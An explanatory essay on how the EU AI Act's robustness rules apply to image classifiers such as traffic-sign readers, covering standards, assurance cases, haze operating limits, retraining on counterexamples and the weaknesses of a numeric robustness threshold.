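The European Commission's *Article 15*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires developers to give high-risk AI systems an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and to state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and backup or fail-safe plans can contribute to this. A separate paragraph about attacks covers adversarial examples, so a sign misread in haze and an attacker's pixel changes fall under different duties. Neither paragraph sets a required level of robustness or a pixel distance.

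In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the standards that will add detail to them. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes a checklist for whether the developer has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and has recorded tests under difficult conditions. A developer could include haze limits in such a record.

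These duties don't apply yet. Under an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 15 won't apply directly to a sign reader in a car or a runway detector in an aircraft, because the Act leaves vehicles and aviation to their own laws. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules. A classifier that reads X-rays may come directly under Article 15, though the Commission can limit the duties where medical device law already gives equal protection.

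Standards would normally supply the missing detail. Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply if it follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one such standard, on quality management. International documents already exist, including ISO/IEC 24029-2 on formal methods for assessing neural networks and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI safety in road vehicles, but following them does not create that presumption.

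Without an official threshold, a developer has to argue that the system is safe enough. An assurance case sets out this argument by linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions. For a sign reader it might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could still make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The network reads the tested signs correctly in simulated haze up to 0.2 | A proof for each sign | A bug in the verifier, or rounding on the installed chip |
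| It does so for nearly all signs on the route | A random sample of signs from the route | New or damaged signs |
| Real fog affects it much as the formula does | Recordings in measured fog | Dust, smoke or a different camera |
| The vehicle stays safe when the network misreads a sign | Tests of the whole vehicle | A map that is wrong in the same place |

Smallest-change counterexamples and proofs are direct evidence for the top row, but an assessor who accepts them as evidence for the bottom row has skipped two steps.

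### Setting operating limits

An operating limit is a condition beyond which the system must slow down, hand over to a person or stop relying on the camera. Engineers can use counterexamples to make a reasonable first estimate of this limit. If a sign reader must be right 99 percent of the time, its robustness curve drops below 99 percent at a haze level of 0.25, and the fog sensor can be off by 0.05, the limit should be no higher than 0.20. Engineers can then use recordings in real fog to confirm or lower it.

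A counterexample in light haze is a good reason to tighten the limit, but failing to find one is not a good reason to relax it.

Grese and Pasareanu suggest using verified regions as runtime guards, so that a system relies on the network only when the input lies inside one. This could work well for a network with a few inputs. But nearly every new photograph would probably fall outside the verified regions, so the guard would reject almost all of them and be of little use.

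### Retraining on counterexamples

Engineers can also use counterexamples to decide what to add to the training data, as Grese and Pasareanu recommend. There is some evidence that training on artificial pictures can help with real ones. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on equal parts of synthetic and ordinary ImageNet pictures improved its accuracy on real photographs taken under changed conditions, without a significant loss on ImageNet. The fog detectors that gained nothing in real fog show that such training doesn't always help. It is sensible to retrain when engineers find a counterexample within the expected weather, preferably one they can reproduce with a real camera.

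After retraining, the old counterexamples are a poor test of the new network. Taori and colleagues showed why with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 mislabels them. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on the set. Above that level, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Pictures selected because they fool one network can therefore exaggerate how much a slightly better one has improved. Engineers should run a new search on images kept out of the retraining, and check that other kinds of image change haven't become more damaging.

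### Why a limit makes a poor pass mark

If a regulator approved any sign reader whose average haze limit was above 0.6, developers would train for that haze formula, which might leave their networks less robust to changes in contrast or to dust. They could also train many networks and submit the one that scored highest, partly by luck. The best of ten networks is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which is about 10 points for Le and Cao's Mars networks at a distance of 0.0007. At that distance the correlation between the two halves of the test was 0.455, so a network 10 points above average on one half would probably be only about 5 points above average on the other.

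Regulators need rules they can apply consistently, and a number is easier to enforce than an argument. A minimum limit could serve as one condition among several, especially against attackers, who will look for the nearest counterexample. It would be more useful for refusing approval than for granting it. A reproducible error in mist that the camera will encounter every week should block approval until the developer has fixed it or restricted the system's use. A classifier with no such error still has to perform well in real fog, on the camera and in the vehicle that will use it.
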